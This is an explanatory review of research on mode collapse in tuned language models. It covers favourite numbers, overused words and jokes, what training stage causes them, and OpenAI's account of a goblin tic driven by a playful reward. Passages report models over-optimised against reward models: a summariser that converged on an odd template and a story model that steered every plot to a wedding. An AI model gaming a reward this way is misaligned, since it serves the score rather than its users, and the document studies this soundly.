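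Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence that language models represent the world internally, but much less evidence about whether they have desires. They quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something means being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. This defines desires partly in terms of beliefs. They see instability as perhaps the most serious threat to the claim that models have desires. A small change to a prompt can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as using many means to one end.

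They consider two replies. One is that each conversation creates a separate agent with its own desires, and the other is that a single steady aim, such as pleasing the user, underlies the variety. They also note that users supply an agent's goals, that an agent usually starts each session afresh, and that current alignment training may produce only shallow tendencies that change with the prompt. They conclude that the question is open.

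Small habits are among the most repeatable things models do. GPT-4o, for example, gave 42 in call after call with no memory of the earlier ones. If each call creates a new agent, then more than 150 new agents gave the same number. But Goldstein and Levinstein are looking for an end that stays stable across different means, and here only one means has appeared.

### Tastes with a history

Those who refuse to call a model's habit a preference often argue that training put it there. Defenders of the preference view reply that upbringing can create real preferences, as evolution did with the taste for sugar. Someone who grew up drinking coffee with cardamom may want it that way for life, and conditioning may fully explain the taste without making it fake.

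Goldstein and Levinstein make the same kind of argument about understanding. Some people object that a system trained to predict words can only match patterns. They reply that people also learn by recognising patterns, and that the abilities the training produces are what matter.

The argument is sound, but it only removes an objection. It gives no evidence that any particular habit is a preference, because reinforcement and other kinds of conditioning can produce reflexes as well as desires. Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal that had come before food. An experienced driver in the passenger seat presses a foot to the floor when the car ahead brakes, without any desire to press the floor.

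If a tendency's origin can't be evidence against its being a preference, it can't be evidence for it either, which some defenders of the view overlook. Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences they found "private", meaning that the models have them in roughly the way individual people have their own. They base this partly on the lack of an obvious source in training. For example, a company that sells automation would be unlikely to teach its models to avoid tedious work. But a tendency that no one intended could as easily be a by-product of training as a preference.

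It is also not clear that the source is missing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no base models to compare, and the human writing used to train models contains many complaints about tedious work, which could be the source. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that pre-training data has a similar effect, because the rankings produced by different models become more alike as the models get larger.

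Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to have a particular attitude to risk, at two known strengths, and then estimated that attitude from its choices on menus it had never seen in training. The estimates were close to both targets. A disposition whose origin was fully known therefore carried over to new choices, as one would expect of a preference.

### A loaded die and a favourite colour

A die loaded to land on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time has a stable tendency, but nobody thinks it prefers six. Yet it passes the tests of coherence better than any language model. If we throw it repeatedly and count only the throws that show a six or a one, six comes up five times in six. Counted this way, the results for every pair of faces fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with the logarithm of each face's probability as its score. With enough throws, the comparisons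 will never form a cycle, and the fitted utilities will predict every held-out comparison.

So a coherent ranking can't be what makes something a preference. *Utility Engineering* is impressive because its ranking covered 500 outcomes that the models had to read and understand, whereas a die has only six faces and can't respond to new outcomes.

The other extreme is a person whose favourite colour is green. Green is no better than blue, the person can't explain the choice, and a different childhood might have led to a different favourite. The favourite is still a preference, so a habit can be arbitrary and still be a preference. The remaining question is what the person has that the die lacks.

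Part of the answer is that a person who prefers green will pick it however the choice is presented, whether from a paint chart, a row of bicycles or a list in another language, as long as they can tell which option is green. The die's bias towards six appears only when it is rolled.

Information can also change what the person chooses, but not how the die lands. If the person wants a green wall and learns that a green paint dries brown, they will choose another tin. Their choice depends on both a belief and a desire, which Stalnaker's definition combines.

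Finally, the person will go to some trouble to get a green bicycle. If the shop has none, they may order one, pay slightly more, or buy a blue one and paint it. The die does nothing like this, as the tilted table showed.

Feelings may also be part of the difference, since the person presumably enjoys looking at green. But the theories in this section deliberately leave feelings out, and no experiment can currently show whether a language model has them.

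Not every human favourite meets all these conditions. Some people say their favourite colour is green but have never bought anything green. Most of us would probably still say they slightly prefer it. Unlike the die's tendency, their preference would presumably decide a choice between two scarves that were otherwise equal. If a model's favourite number or word is a preference at all, it is likely to be this weak, so a fair test shouldn't require the model to make a great effort for it.

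### Dispositions that are not desires

A verbal habit falls between the die and the favourite colour. A man says "basically" in every other sentence, whether he is talking about football or tax law. He picked the habit up from other speakers, but it is his own, and his friends could identify him by it. Yet he doesn't want to say "basically". He may not know that he does it, he may wince at a recording of himself, and if someone breaks him of the habit, he won't look for other ways to use the word.

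Lederman and Mahowald provide the theory for this case, though they don't apply it to mode collapse. They observe that people's desires don't explain everything people do. Shivering, digestion and slips of the tongue need a biological explanation. Similarly, they say, we may have to explain some of what language models do by their training data and objectives, even if attributing beliefs and desires explains the rest. One can therefore treat GPT-4o's tendency to answer 42 as a tic without deciding whether the model wants anything.

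Strict followers of Samuelson will object that a stable disposition to choose is a preference by definition, so no stable disposition can be a mere habit. But when a model keeps choosing "A", they treat this as a bias and correct for it, which suggests that they draw the distinction too. Someone who thinks habits are only a sharpened distribution may instead ask what the word "disposition" adds. It adds a prediction that the speaker will show the habit across subjects. If the model tuned to write "big" does use the word in stories, emails and code comments, then calling this a trait of the model is more informative than listing its probabilities prompt by prompt.

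I would expect most small habits to fall here.

### Where the views part

The three readings agree about what a tuned model says when someone repeats a familiar prompt. They differ over four other matters.

| Point in dispute | If the habit is only a sharpened distribution | If it is a tic | If it is a preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether tuning adds anything new | Old leanings grow, or the rewards account for the change | Either answer fits | Either answer fits, but a "private" preference needs a source outside the rewards |
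| What training rewarded | The answer itself, or something that happened to come with it | Usually something else, such as a confident tone | Most plausibly an end that the model could reach in several ways |
| Whether the habit survives rewording | Only where the new prompt resembles the old ones | Across subjects, but perhaps not when the question becomes an explicit choice | Wherever the model can tell that the same thing is on offer |
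| Whether it motivates anything | No | No | Yes for interpretationists, while revealed preference doesn't require it |

Evidence about where a habit came from can't by itself show whether it is a preference, but it does change what we should expect. A model rewarded for one fixed phrase could earn the reward by learning only the phrase, whereas a model rewarded for a result, however it got there, is more likely to have learned to pursue the result.

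Rewording is a harder test for the preference view, since a favourite that disappears when the request is reworded isn't a stable disposition to choose that thing, even by Samuelson's standard. Motivation matters most for safety, and a positive result there would be much stronger evidence than a negative one. If a model took extra steps to bring about a favoured answer, hardly anyone would still call the tendency a tic. But a model that took no such steps might still have a favourite, just as some people have a favourite colour that doesn't affect what they do.

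## Does tuning sharpen old tendencies or install new ones?

Comparing the base model with the tuned one can show whether tuning merely sharpened the distribution. Pure sharpening raises every probability to the same power, which widens the gaps between answers but keeps their order. If the base model gives 42 more often than 17, and 17 more often than 60, so will the sharpened model, and its most common answer will be the same. If tuning reverses the order, it has added something that the base distribution did not contain.

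If a base model gives 15 and 17 almost equal probabilities, a small change in the prompt could swap their order, so a swap after tuning is weak evidence that tuning installed a new tendency. The evidence is much stronger if the tuned model almost never gives an answer that its base model clearly favoured. Even then, the reversal doesn't show where the new tendency came from, which could be a taste that raters share, a quirk in the example answers or an accident of training.

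### A first attempt in 2022

In its 2022 post, Conjecture compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, the original GPT-3 base model. When prompted for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, slightly favouring 42. The tuned model strongly favoured 97. Across many prompts, its top choice was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of roughly 10 to 70 per cent. The rest of its ranking of the numbers appeared unrelated to davinci's, although both models often put 42 first. The comparison is rough because davinci was probably not the exact model that OpenAI had tuned.

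Some people had suggested to the post's writer that tuning simply lowers the temperature, sharpening each next-token distribution. If so, a higher temperature should bring the old variety back. At a temperature of 1.4, the answers to "are bugs real?" hardly changed. At 1.9, they stayed close to the same template, in which the question has no one answer, until they broke down into nonsense.

When the writer altered parts of these answers and let the model continue from there, it often returned to the same closing sentence, once word for word. The writer had found nothing similar in the base model, even at low temperatures. These are one person's observations of one model on a few prompts, so they can't show how common the effect is.

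### Fifteen pairs of models, measured exactly

Counting answers is a poor way to compare the ranking of unlikely ones. In 100 calls, a number with a true probability of 3.3 per cent will typically come up one to five times. Ansari's exact calculation avoids this noise. It covered 18 open-weight model lines with at most 8 billion parameters each, and in 15 of them both the base and tuned models gave usable answers.

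For numbers from 1 to 30, tuning made the distribution less uniform in all 15 pairs. Total variation distance from uniform rose least in SmolLM2-1.7B, from 0.145 to 0.260, and most in Google's Gemma-3-4b, from 0.135 to 0.966. A model that always gave the same number would score 0.967. Eight of the pairs belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so these are not 15 independent results, but the seven pairs from four other developers also became less uniform. The sampler was not responsible, since cutting off the least likely tokens, as many chat services do, changed the distributions by a median of only 0.035.

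Pure sharpening also makes a distribution less uniform, so the order test depends on which numbers gained probability and which lost it. The table gives six of the pairs.

| Model | Base modal answer | Tuned modal answer | Probability of 17, base | Probability of 17, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 17 | 19.9% | 95.7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 17 | 17 | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 15 | 17 | 6.9% | 98.0% |
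| Gemma-3-4b | 5 | 17 | 3.1% | 99.96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 | 15 | 17.8% | 0.04% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17 | 14 | 15.4% | 0.3% |

Qwen3-8B seems to show sharpening. If the other 29 numbers had shared the remaining probability equally, raising every probability to a power of about 3.3 would have produced the change in the probability of 17. In Qwen3-4B the top answer changed, but the base model gave 15 and 17 the same probability to one decimal place, so the change is very weak evidence that tuning installed a new tendency.

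In Gemma-3-4b, by contrast, the base model gave 17 a slightly below-average probability and was about twice as likely to output 5. Sharpening would have made 17 even rarer, but the tuned model outputs it practically every time. Qwen3-1.7B's base model gave 17 more than five times the uniform probability, but its tuned version almost never outputs it.

The most common answer changed in 12 of the 15 pairs. Ansari concludes that tuning reliably concentrates a model's answers on one number, but that the number varies from model to model and can't be predicted from the base model.

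The prompts were not identical, which weakens the comparison a little. Ansari gave base models two solved examples followed by the question, and gave tuned models their usual chat format with the reply already begun. A change of format could easily reverse the order of two nearly tied numbers, but it seems unlikely to reduce the frequency of 17 from 18 per cent to almost nothing.

### Old leanings and new ones

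On shorter ranges, tuned models mostly kept the base models' most common answers. Ansari tested the tuned models in two chat set-ups, which gave 33 tuned conditions. When the range was 1 to 5, the most common answer was 3 for 13 of the 16 base models and in 30 of the 33 tuned conditions. When it was 1 to 10, the most common answer was 7 for 11 base models and in 28 tuned conditions.

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, found the same pattern with a different method. They collected 1,500 random numbers between 0 and 10 from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and from each of four tuned versions, at two model sizes. The base models already gave 7 most often, by a modest margin, and the tuned versions gave it far more often.

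This agreement disappears on longer ranges. Between 1 and 100, the tuned models' most common favourite was 42, in 13 of 33 conditions, followed by 73 in six. The base models' most common favourite was 50, which only four of the 16 shared. Tuning did not give the models a common favourite for the middle ranges either. Between 1 and 30, the probability of 17 rose in ten pairs and fell in five. The models probably disagree on longer ranges because a base model choosing among 100 numbers has many near-ties, so small differences in training can decide its favourite.

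Tuning strengthened an existing tendency to avoid endpoints. When picking a number from a range, base models gave the lowest and highest numbers 0.30 to 0.60 times as often as the average number in between, and tuned models almost never gave them. Tuning also strengthened a weak tendency to pick odd numbers between 1 and 100. After removing the endpoints, the multiples of five and each model's most common answer, Ansari found that odd numbers were 1.16 times as likely as even ones in the median base model and 2.09 times as likely in the median tuned condition.

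Avoiding round numbers is a better candidate for a tendency that tuning installs. Base models gave multiples of ten about as often as expected by chance (0.92 to 1.12 times their uniform share). In tuned models, the median share was 0.12 for the range 1 to 20, 0.06 for 1 to 30, and 0.00 for 1 to 100.

Some of that drop would follow from any collapse, because a model that puts nearly everything on 42 has little left for other numbers, round or not. Ansari removed the modal answer from the odd-even comparison for this reason, but left it in the round-number one. The favourite numbers are stronger evidence of a new tendency. Between 1 and 100, six of the 16 base models had 50 or 10 as their modal answer, so sharpening alone would have made those six collapse onto a round number. Ansari names the favourites in 24 of the 33 tuned conditions, and none of them is round.

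Ansari suspects that post-training data carries human habits of choosing numbers, but did not test this. The psychologists Kubovy and Psotka (1976) proposed that people try to pick a number that looks spontaneous, which rules out the ends of the range, the middle and the even numbers. The tuned models fit this only partly. They avoid the ends and often choose 7, but their most common choice between 1 and 5 is the middle number, and the theory does not cover round numbers.

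West and Potts found another habit that is hard to trace to an old tendency. They asked the same models for ten random numbers in a row, again from 0 to 10. A truly random sequence usually contains about three repeats, and only about one in 650 contains none. The base models' sequences most often had three repeats, while those from every tuned version most often had none. Sequences without repeats cover more of the range, so three of the four larger tuned models looked more uniform than their base models, even though their sequences were further from random. Since the base models repeated numbers about as often as chance would predict, there was hardly any tendency for tuning to sharpen.

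A similar change appeared when the models played rock-paper-scissors against a program that knew their probabilities. The tuned versions became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss, while the base models showed no consistent pattern. People also tend to avoid repeats when they invent random sequences and to grow more confident after a good result, so the tuned models may have picked up human habits.

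West and Potts also ran small poetry contests, which suggest how raters could add new tendencies. People compared four-line poems by the base model and two tuned versions on four topics. The base model wrote the most original poem on every topic but never the most pleasant one. Overall preference correlated with pleasantness (0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). Training on such judgments would reward pleasant poems even where the base model seldom wrote them, which can change the order of a model's outputs from most to least likely. The contests used only five poems per model on each topic, so the correlations are rough.

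### Which stage of training is responsible?

Researchers first attributed mode collapse to RLHF. The correction to Conjecture's post describes how its writer came to believe, mistakenly, that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. The model's confidence in very specific outcomes looked like an effect of reinforcement learning, which strengthened that belief. The writer mentioned it to dozens of people over several months, and none of them objected. OpenAI had written only that its deployed models used the same human feedback data and a "similar but slightly different" training method.

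The correction did not rule out RLHF as a cause of mode collapse. The post also describes a summarising model that OpenAI deliberately over-trained against a reward model. That model wrote its summaries to one odd template, which included typing errors. In 2023, Arthur Conmy and Beren Millidge went further than the correction, arguing in the post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* that RLHF was not a distinctive cause.

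Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues studied the question the same year in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) report in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* that the study found RLHF made summaries less varied, both among answers to one prompt and across prompts. The loss across prompts would fit a model that writes every text in the same manner. For instruction following, however, RLHF made no meaningful difference to diversity, so the study does not support a simple rule that RLHF causes collapse.

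Later researchers could measure each stage of tuning separately because some developers had begun to publish their models at every step. Jang and colleagues asked each version of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to sample from five stated distributions, such as a fair coin. The average total variation distance between the samples and the stated distributions was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

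Supervised fine-tuning, which uses no reward, therefore accounts for about two-fifths of the increase. These figures can't show what each method would do alone, because each stage started from the model produced by the previous one.

Jang and colleagues tested whether any long stretch of extra training would have the same effect. They used Qwen2.5-Coder, which Alibaba made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens that were not instructions. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the chat version of the same base model scored 0.540.

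In their most direct test, they subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's to isolate the update from tuning. They then scaled that update and added it back to the base model. A scale of 0 gives the base model, 1 gives the tuned model, and 1.25 goes beyond anything the developers released. For OLMo-2, the update covers only supervised fine-tuning.

| Share of update added | OLMo-2: distance from target | OLMo-2: probability of modal answer | Qwen2.5: distance from target | Qwen2.5: probability of modal answer |
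|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

All these versions received the same prompt, so the change in their answers must come from the weights. This removes much of the worry about prompt formats, although format does matter somewhat: Qwen2.5's chat version scored 0.540 in its own chat format and 0.459 here. The gradual rise is also what we would expect if the update only sharpened existing tendencies, but neither measure records which answer ranks first. A model whose top answer moved from 5 to 17 as the update grew could produce similar figures. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what caused the narrowing, but very weak evidence about whether the answers kept their order.

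The training data matters as well as the method. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, the next generation of the same model family, through separate training routes. For each prompt in 15 kinds of task, they collected 16 answers and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety each stage removed or restored, in percentage points.

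| Route | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasoning model) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (chat model) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety when it was trained on about 2.3 million examples that two other language models had written. The Instruct model started from the fine-tuned Think model, but its examples came from a wider set of sources, and it regained some variety before DPO removed more. A model that learns by imitating two already tuned models is likely to pick up their tendencies, whatever the tendencies of its own base model.

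The models in the last row kept their variety after reinforcement learning, even though this stage had no KL penalty. Without the penalty, the formula in the earlier section keeps only the highest-scoring answers, but all correct answers tie when the reward is for correctness. These models may also have kept their variety partly because training had taught them little. On a set of school mathematics problems, they got 50 to 61 per cent right at the first attempt, against 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

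Some of the variety that the other models lost came from wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct answers, less than a tenth of the loss remained on one set of programming problems, but 83 per cent remained on a test of following precise instructions. A model that stops giving wrong answers has changed how it ranks its outputs, but only because it has learned the task.

Their results for story writing are harder to explain as a drop in temperature. During training, the Think model's stories became much more alike in meaning, with a measure of variety in meaning falling from 0.54 to 0.20, while a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80. A lower temperature would normally make the wording more repetitive too. However, the comparison may overstate the tuned model's gain in varied wording, because base models often loop at low temperatures, and Karouzos and colleagues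 sampled every model at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model.

### Tuned models that vary too much

Comparing a tuned model with its base model shows that tuning narrows the distribution, but not whether the result is too narrow for a given purpose. Skobelev and colleagues compared tuned models with people instead. They measured how often two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided the model's rate by the human rate. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are too alike, and one below 1 means they vary too much.

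Skobelev and colleagues tested two Gemma models and two Qwen models. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while the smaller Qwen model was close to 1. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of whole programs, the Gemma models were too repetitive, but the Qwen models wrote more varied solutions than human programmers, with the lowest median ratio at 0.74.

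This doesn't contradict the results from paired models. Skobelev and colleagues call their starting points "base models", but all four had already been instruction-tuned. A model's answers can be much less varied than those of the text predictor it came from and still more varied than people's, for instance because programmers tend to solve simple problems in similar ways. The result does contradict the common assumption that a tuned model always gives less varied answers than the people it stands in for.

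Further supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the models towards the human level, whether they started above or below it. With more than about 3,000 survey examples, every median ratio was within 10 per cent of 1. With fewer examples, the smaller Qwen model got worse before it improved, reaching a ratio of 2.22 on one survey.

Skobelev and colleagues trace part of such narrowing to errors that come from learning on limited data. If human answers split evenly between two options, half the training runs might learn a 60–40 split in one direction and half in the other. The runs would be right on average, but each would be slightly too narrow, because two answers from a 60–40 model match 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an even split. Each run would also favour one option when the data did not. If later stages of training amplify these accidental leanings, that would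 explain why similar models settle on different numbers, although nobody has tested this whole sequence directly.

### How far "only sharpened" survives

The strict claim that tuning raises all of the base model's probabilities to the same power is false in general. It works fairly well for short lists, where base models favor 3 or 7 and tuned models favor them more strongly, and for the avoidance of endpoints. It fails for several models on longer ranges, and it does not explain why tuned models avoid repeating numbers.

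In the looser version, rewards can also reorder the answers, so a reversed order is not evidence against it. But this version fits almost any result, because as long as the base model gave every answer some probability, one can choose rewards after the fact that produce the tuned distribution. The claim is only informative if someone measures the rewards independently, and it does not cover the narrowing that comes from supervised fine-tuning, which uses no rewards.

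Even the strangest reversal may require only a small difference in reward. Gemma-3-4b's change from favouring 5 to saying 17 almost every time would need a reward gap of at least 8.5 times β, the strength of the KL penalty. If β were 0.05, the gap would be about 0.4, which corresponds to raters choosing one answer over the other 60 per cent of the time. If β were 0.01, a 52–48 split would be enough. A reward model could easily err by that much. Determining whether this happened with Gemma would require evidence about Google's reward model and training data, which comparing output distributions cannot provide.

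## Where favoured words, jokes and phrases come from

Comparing a base model with its tuned version can show that a habit is new. Explaining the habit also requires access to the rewards and training data, which developers rarely publish. The best-documented exception is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), a post about why the company's models had begun using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, in answers unrelated to folklore.

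### A reward for playfulness

In November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin". Users had complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar in conversation, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. They included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across it a few times. Its use had risen by 175 per cent after the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company didn't find this especially alarming. With GPT-5.4, a few months later, ChatGPT mentioned the creatures much more often, and staff looked for the source.

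Most of the mentions came from ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Users could choose a personality for the assistant, and their choice placed a written instruction, called a system prompt, ahead of the conversation. The Nerdy prompt described an enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension with playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin", a rate per response nearly 80 times that of the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt can explain only part of this, because the passages OpenAI published call for playfulness but do not mention any creature.

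The rest of the explanation is in the reinforcement learning, where OpenAI had used a reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style. Using its coding agent, Codex, the company compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The Nerdy reward scored the outputs with either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets audited. But an answer that mentions a goblin may also be more playful throughout, so the audit can't show that the word itself raised the score. The habit could form either way, because training also makes words more probable if they merely tend to accompany the style that scores well.

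The Nerdy reward applied only to outputs written under the Nerdy prompt, but OpenAI found that mentions of goblins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. Adding a fixed amount to the logit of a rare word would have this effect, because it multiplies the word's probability by about the same factor in every context. An increase of 1 would make "goblin" about 2.7 times as frequent both under the Nerdy prompt, where it was already fairly common, and elsewhere, where it was rare. OpenAI reports no test of whether this happened inside the network, but the figures fit a model that had learned to use the word more in general rather than only for one personality.

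### How the habit fed itself

OpenAI describes a feedback loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers happen to contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
3. The word becomes more frequent in the answers the model generates during training, which developers call rollouts.
4. Developers reuse some of these rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning.
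5. The model learns to imitate the examples and produces the word more readily still.

The last two steps need no reward, so once the fine-tuning examples mention creatures, the habit can grow in contexts that the reward never covered. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most uses of "frog" were justified. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

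These observations make the loop likely, but they don't show how much it contributed. Measuring that would require training a second GPT-5.5 without the creature examples, and OpenAI doesn't report doing this. The mechanism is also plausible because a version of Olmo 3 lost variety by learning from tuned models' text.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured creatures, and filtered training data that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so for that model it added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the instruction forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the query. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing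 it from the weights. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who like the creature references.

OpenAI's figures stop at GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether the changes to training worked. That would require mention rates for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6, which the company released after the post.

### Whether the goblins were a goal

Several features of the case could support the view that the models had acquired a preference. Training rewarded outputs with creatures in them, so a model could have learned to pursue them. The habit then appeared where no one had rewarded it, as a learned goal might. It also covered a family of creatures, which suggests that the model had learned something broader than a tendency to produce one token. However, OpenAI's reward audit covered only "goblin" and "gremlin", and the same reward may have favoured raccoons directly.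 According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki also asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. This is very weak evidence, because models often draw badly in text characters.

However, OpenAI reports nothing that looks like a model seeking chances to mention goblins, such as turning a conversation towards folklore so that one would fit, or giving a worse answer to include one. It also reports no resistance to the Codex instruction. That instruction permits creatures when they are relevant, so a model that wanted to mention them could try to make them relevant. In GPT-5.4 Thinking, mentions fell when OpenAI retired a personality setting, as they would if the habit depended heavily on the prompt.

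The post doesn't mention these points, but that is weak evidence against a goal because OpenAI did not test for one. It counted words, compared reward scores and searched training data, and none of these would reveal a goal if one existed. The account is also the company's own, and outsiders can't inspect the reward signal or the fine-tuning data. The post gives no sample sizes for the audit.

The spread beyond the Nerdy prompt doesn't favour the goal reading, because habits spread too, as with the man who says "basically" on every subject. OpenAI notes that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a behaviour stays within the conditions that produced it, which is as true of tics as of goals. Training explains everything the company observed. If the model had a goal, we would expect further behaviour that nobody has looked for.

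### Stories that ended in weddings

Conjecture's 2022 post on mode collapse describes, secondhand, an older OpenAI GPT model whose continuations all ended up describing a wedding party, whatever opening it was given. Researchers had accidentally over-optimised the model against a reward model that scored text for positive sentiment. The transition to the party usually made sense within the story, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

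The model steered its stories to weddings from many starting points and by different routes, which changed the plot, whereas a goblin metaphor changes only the wording of an answer. The wedding habit is therefore much more like a chess program, which adapts its moves to reach a win, than a loaded die, which lands on one side more often whatever the situation.

The reward can still explain the weddings. A commenter on the post suggested that the sentiment model was weak and probably scored weddings as more positive than other happy events. A wedding would then get the highest score however the story began. If the gap in reward is large enough, it outweighs the starting model's probabilities for what comes next. Training on many openings would also teach the model to reach a wedding from each one.

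To test whether the model was pursuing an ending or only repeating learned routes to it, one could add an obstacle that was absent from training, such as asking for a story with no ceremonies or one set on a ship with a crew of one. The post doesn't report such a test, and the model belongs to OpenAI. Still, of these cases, this one comes closest to a favoured ending that shapes what comes before it, and it came from a reward applied to every prompt.

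### Twenty-five jokes

Researchers can count how often a model's habits appear, but they can rarely trace one to its source. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) traces a stock character in model-written stories, a lighthouse keeper named Elias, to training documents. It is presented as the first study to do this for a specific case of mode collapse.

In early 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, each time in a new conversation (*ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!*, 2023). They used ten wordings of the request, which made no noticeable difference. More than 90 per cent of the 1,008 jokes they received were versions of the same 25. The four most common, about a scarecrow, a tomato, a maths book and some atoms, came up 502 times, about half the total.

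The uneven counts of the 25 jokes are evidence against the researchers' suspicion that OpenAI had given the model a fixed list. A program choosing at random from a list would use its entries about equally often, but the top four jokes appeared more than a hundred times each and the bottom thirteen fewer than 20 times each. All 25 were easy to find online in the same words, so the model had probably memorised them. Some of the remaining jokes were combinations of memorised ones. In one, a man puts his money in a blender because he wants to make time fly, which combines a joke about money in a freezer ("cold hard cash") with one about a watch in a blender.

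As with random numbers, no rater sees the repetition. Another commenter on Conjecture's post proposed a reason why the model settled on old jokes in particular. Puns depend on sound, but language models read text as tokens, which largely leave out how words sound. A model that can't tell a good pun from a bad one does best to repeat lines it has already seen used as jokes. Jentzsch and Kersting's other experiments fit this. ChatGPT explained real jokes accurately, but it also made up explanations for invalid ones, and features typical of jokes could mislead it about whether a sentence was a joke. Nobody has tested the proposal directly. If it is right, the model repeats the scarecrow joke because it is a safe choice, and it need not be fond of the joke.

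That count describes a model that is long out of date, and newer evidence is thinner. *Verbalized Sampling* reports the flat-tyre joke, and *Persona Generators* (2026), a study of how to simulate more varied characters, maps the jokes that standard prompting methods produced. These cluster around skeletons, atoms, a snail that walks into a car dealership, and someone called "Old man Hemlock". Atoms were also among the favourites in 2023. The snail is probably new, because its joke is a short narrative, and all but one of the 1,008 earlier jokes were a question with an answer. The map gives no counts, so it shows that models still return to a few jokes, but not whether they do so as heavily as ChatGPT did.

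Poems show that models can still produce alternatives to their favoured phrases. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models and found that the models were repetitive on common forms and topics but approached human diversity on unusual prompts. It concludes that models can write varied poems but "avoid doing so", and calls this laziness. Laziness suggests a wish to save effort, but a model does the same amount of computation for each token of a stock poem as for each token of an original one. It is plainer to say that original poems have low probabilities and turn up when someone draws enough samples. This is what one would expect if tuning had made the alternatives rare without removing them.

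### Words that raters barely favour

Tuned models are also known for overusing words such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore". Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for such words by comparing how the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B continued nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from their midpoints. The abstracts were from 2020, before chatbots were common.

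"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the tuned one, an increase of more than 8,000 per cent. The percentage is unreliable because 0.6 per million is only one or two uses in the base model's 2.3 million words, but the tuned model used the word more than a hundred times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 per million to 124.9. The tuned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and 813 of them were also significantly more common in its text than in the human-written second halves of the abstracts.

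In the second part of the study, Juzek and Ward tested whether raters would reward such words. They had the tuned model write many abstracts from the same keywords, then picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one abstract used many more words from their list than the other. They recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South because technology companies often hire raters there. They dropped nearly half, mostly for failing attention checks. In the remaining 4,039 judgments, people chose the abstract with more listed words 52.4 per cent of the time.

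That lean is tiny, but if two texts started out equally likely, training at a β of 0.01 would make the favoured one about 15,000 times as likely as the other. So a strong habit could come from a preference too small for any individual rater to notice in themselves.

"Nuanced", the word whose use rose most, is also the biggest problem for this explanation. People chose the richer version only 46.6 per cent of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Training on these raters' choices would have made the word rarer. Juzek and Ward suggest that it may have stood out to participants, as "delve" had done in earlier work. Llama's own raters might have reacted differently, but more data is needed, and Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern only after the experiment.

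Their design also can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning, because the tuned Llama had undergone both. They thought instruction tuning was an unlikely cause, but supervised fine-tuning caused much of the narrowing in OLMo-2 and Olmo 3 and was partly responsible for the goblin loop.

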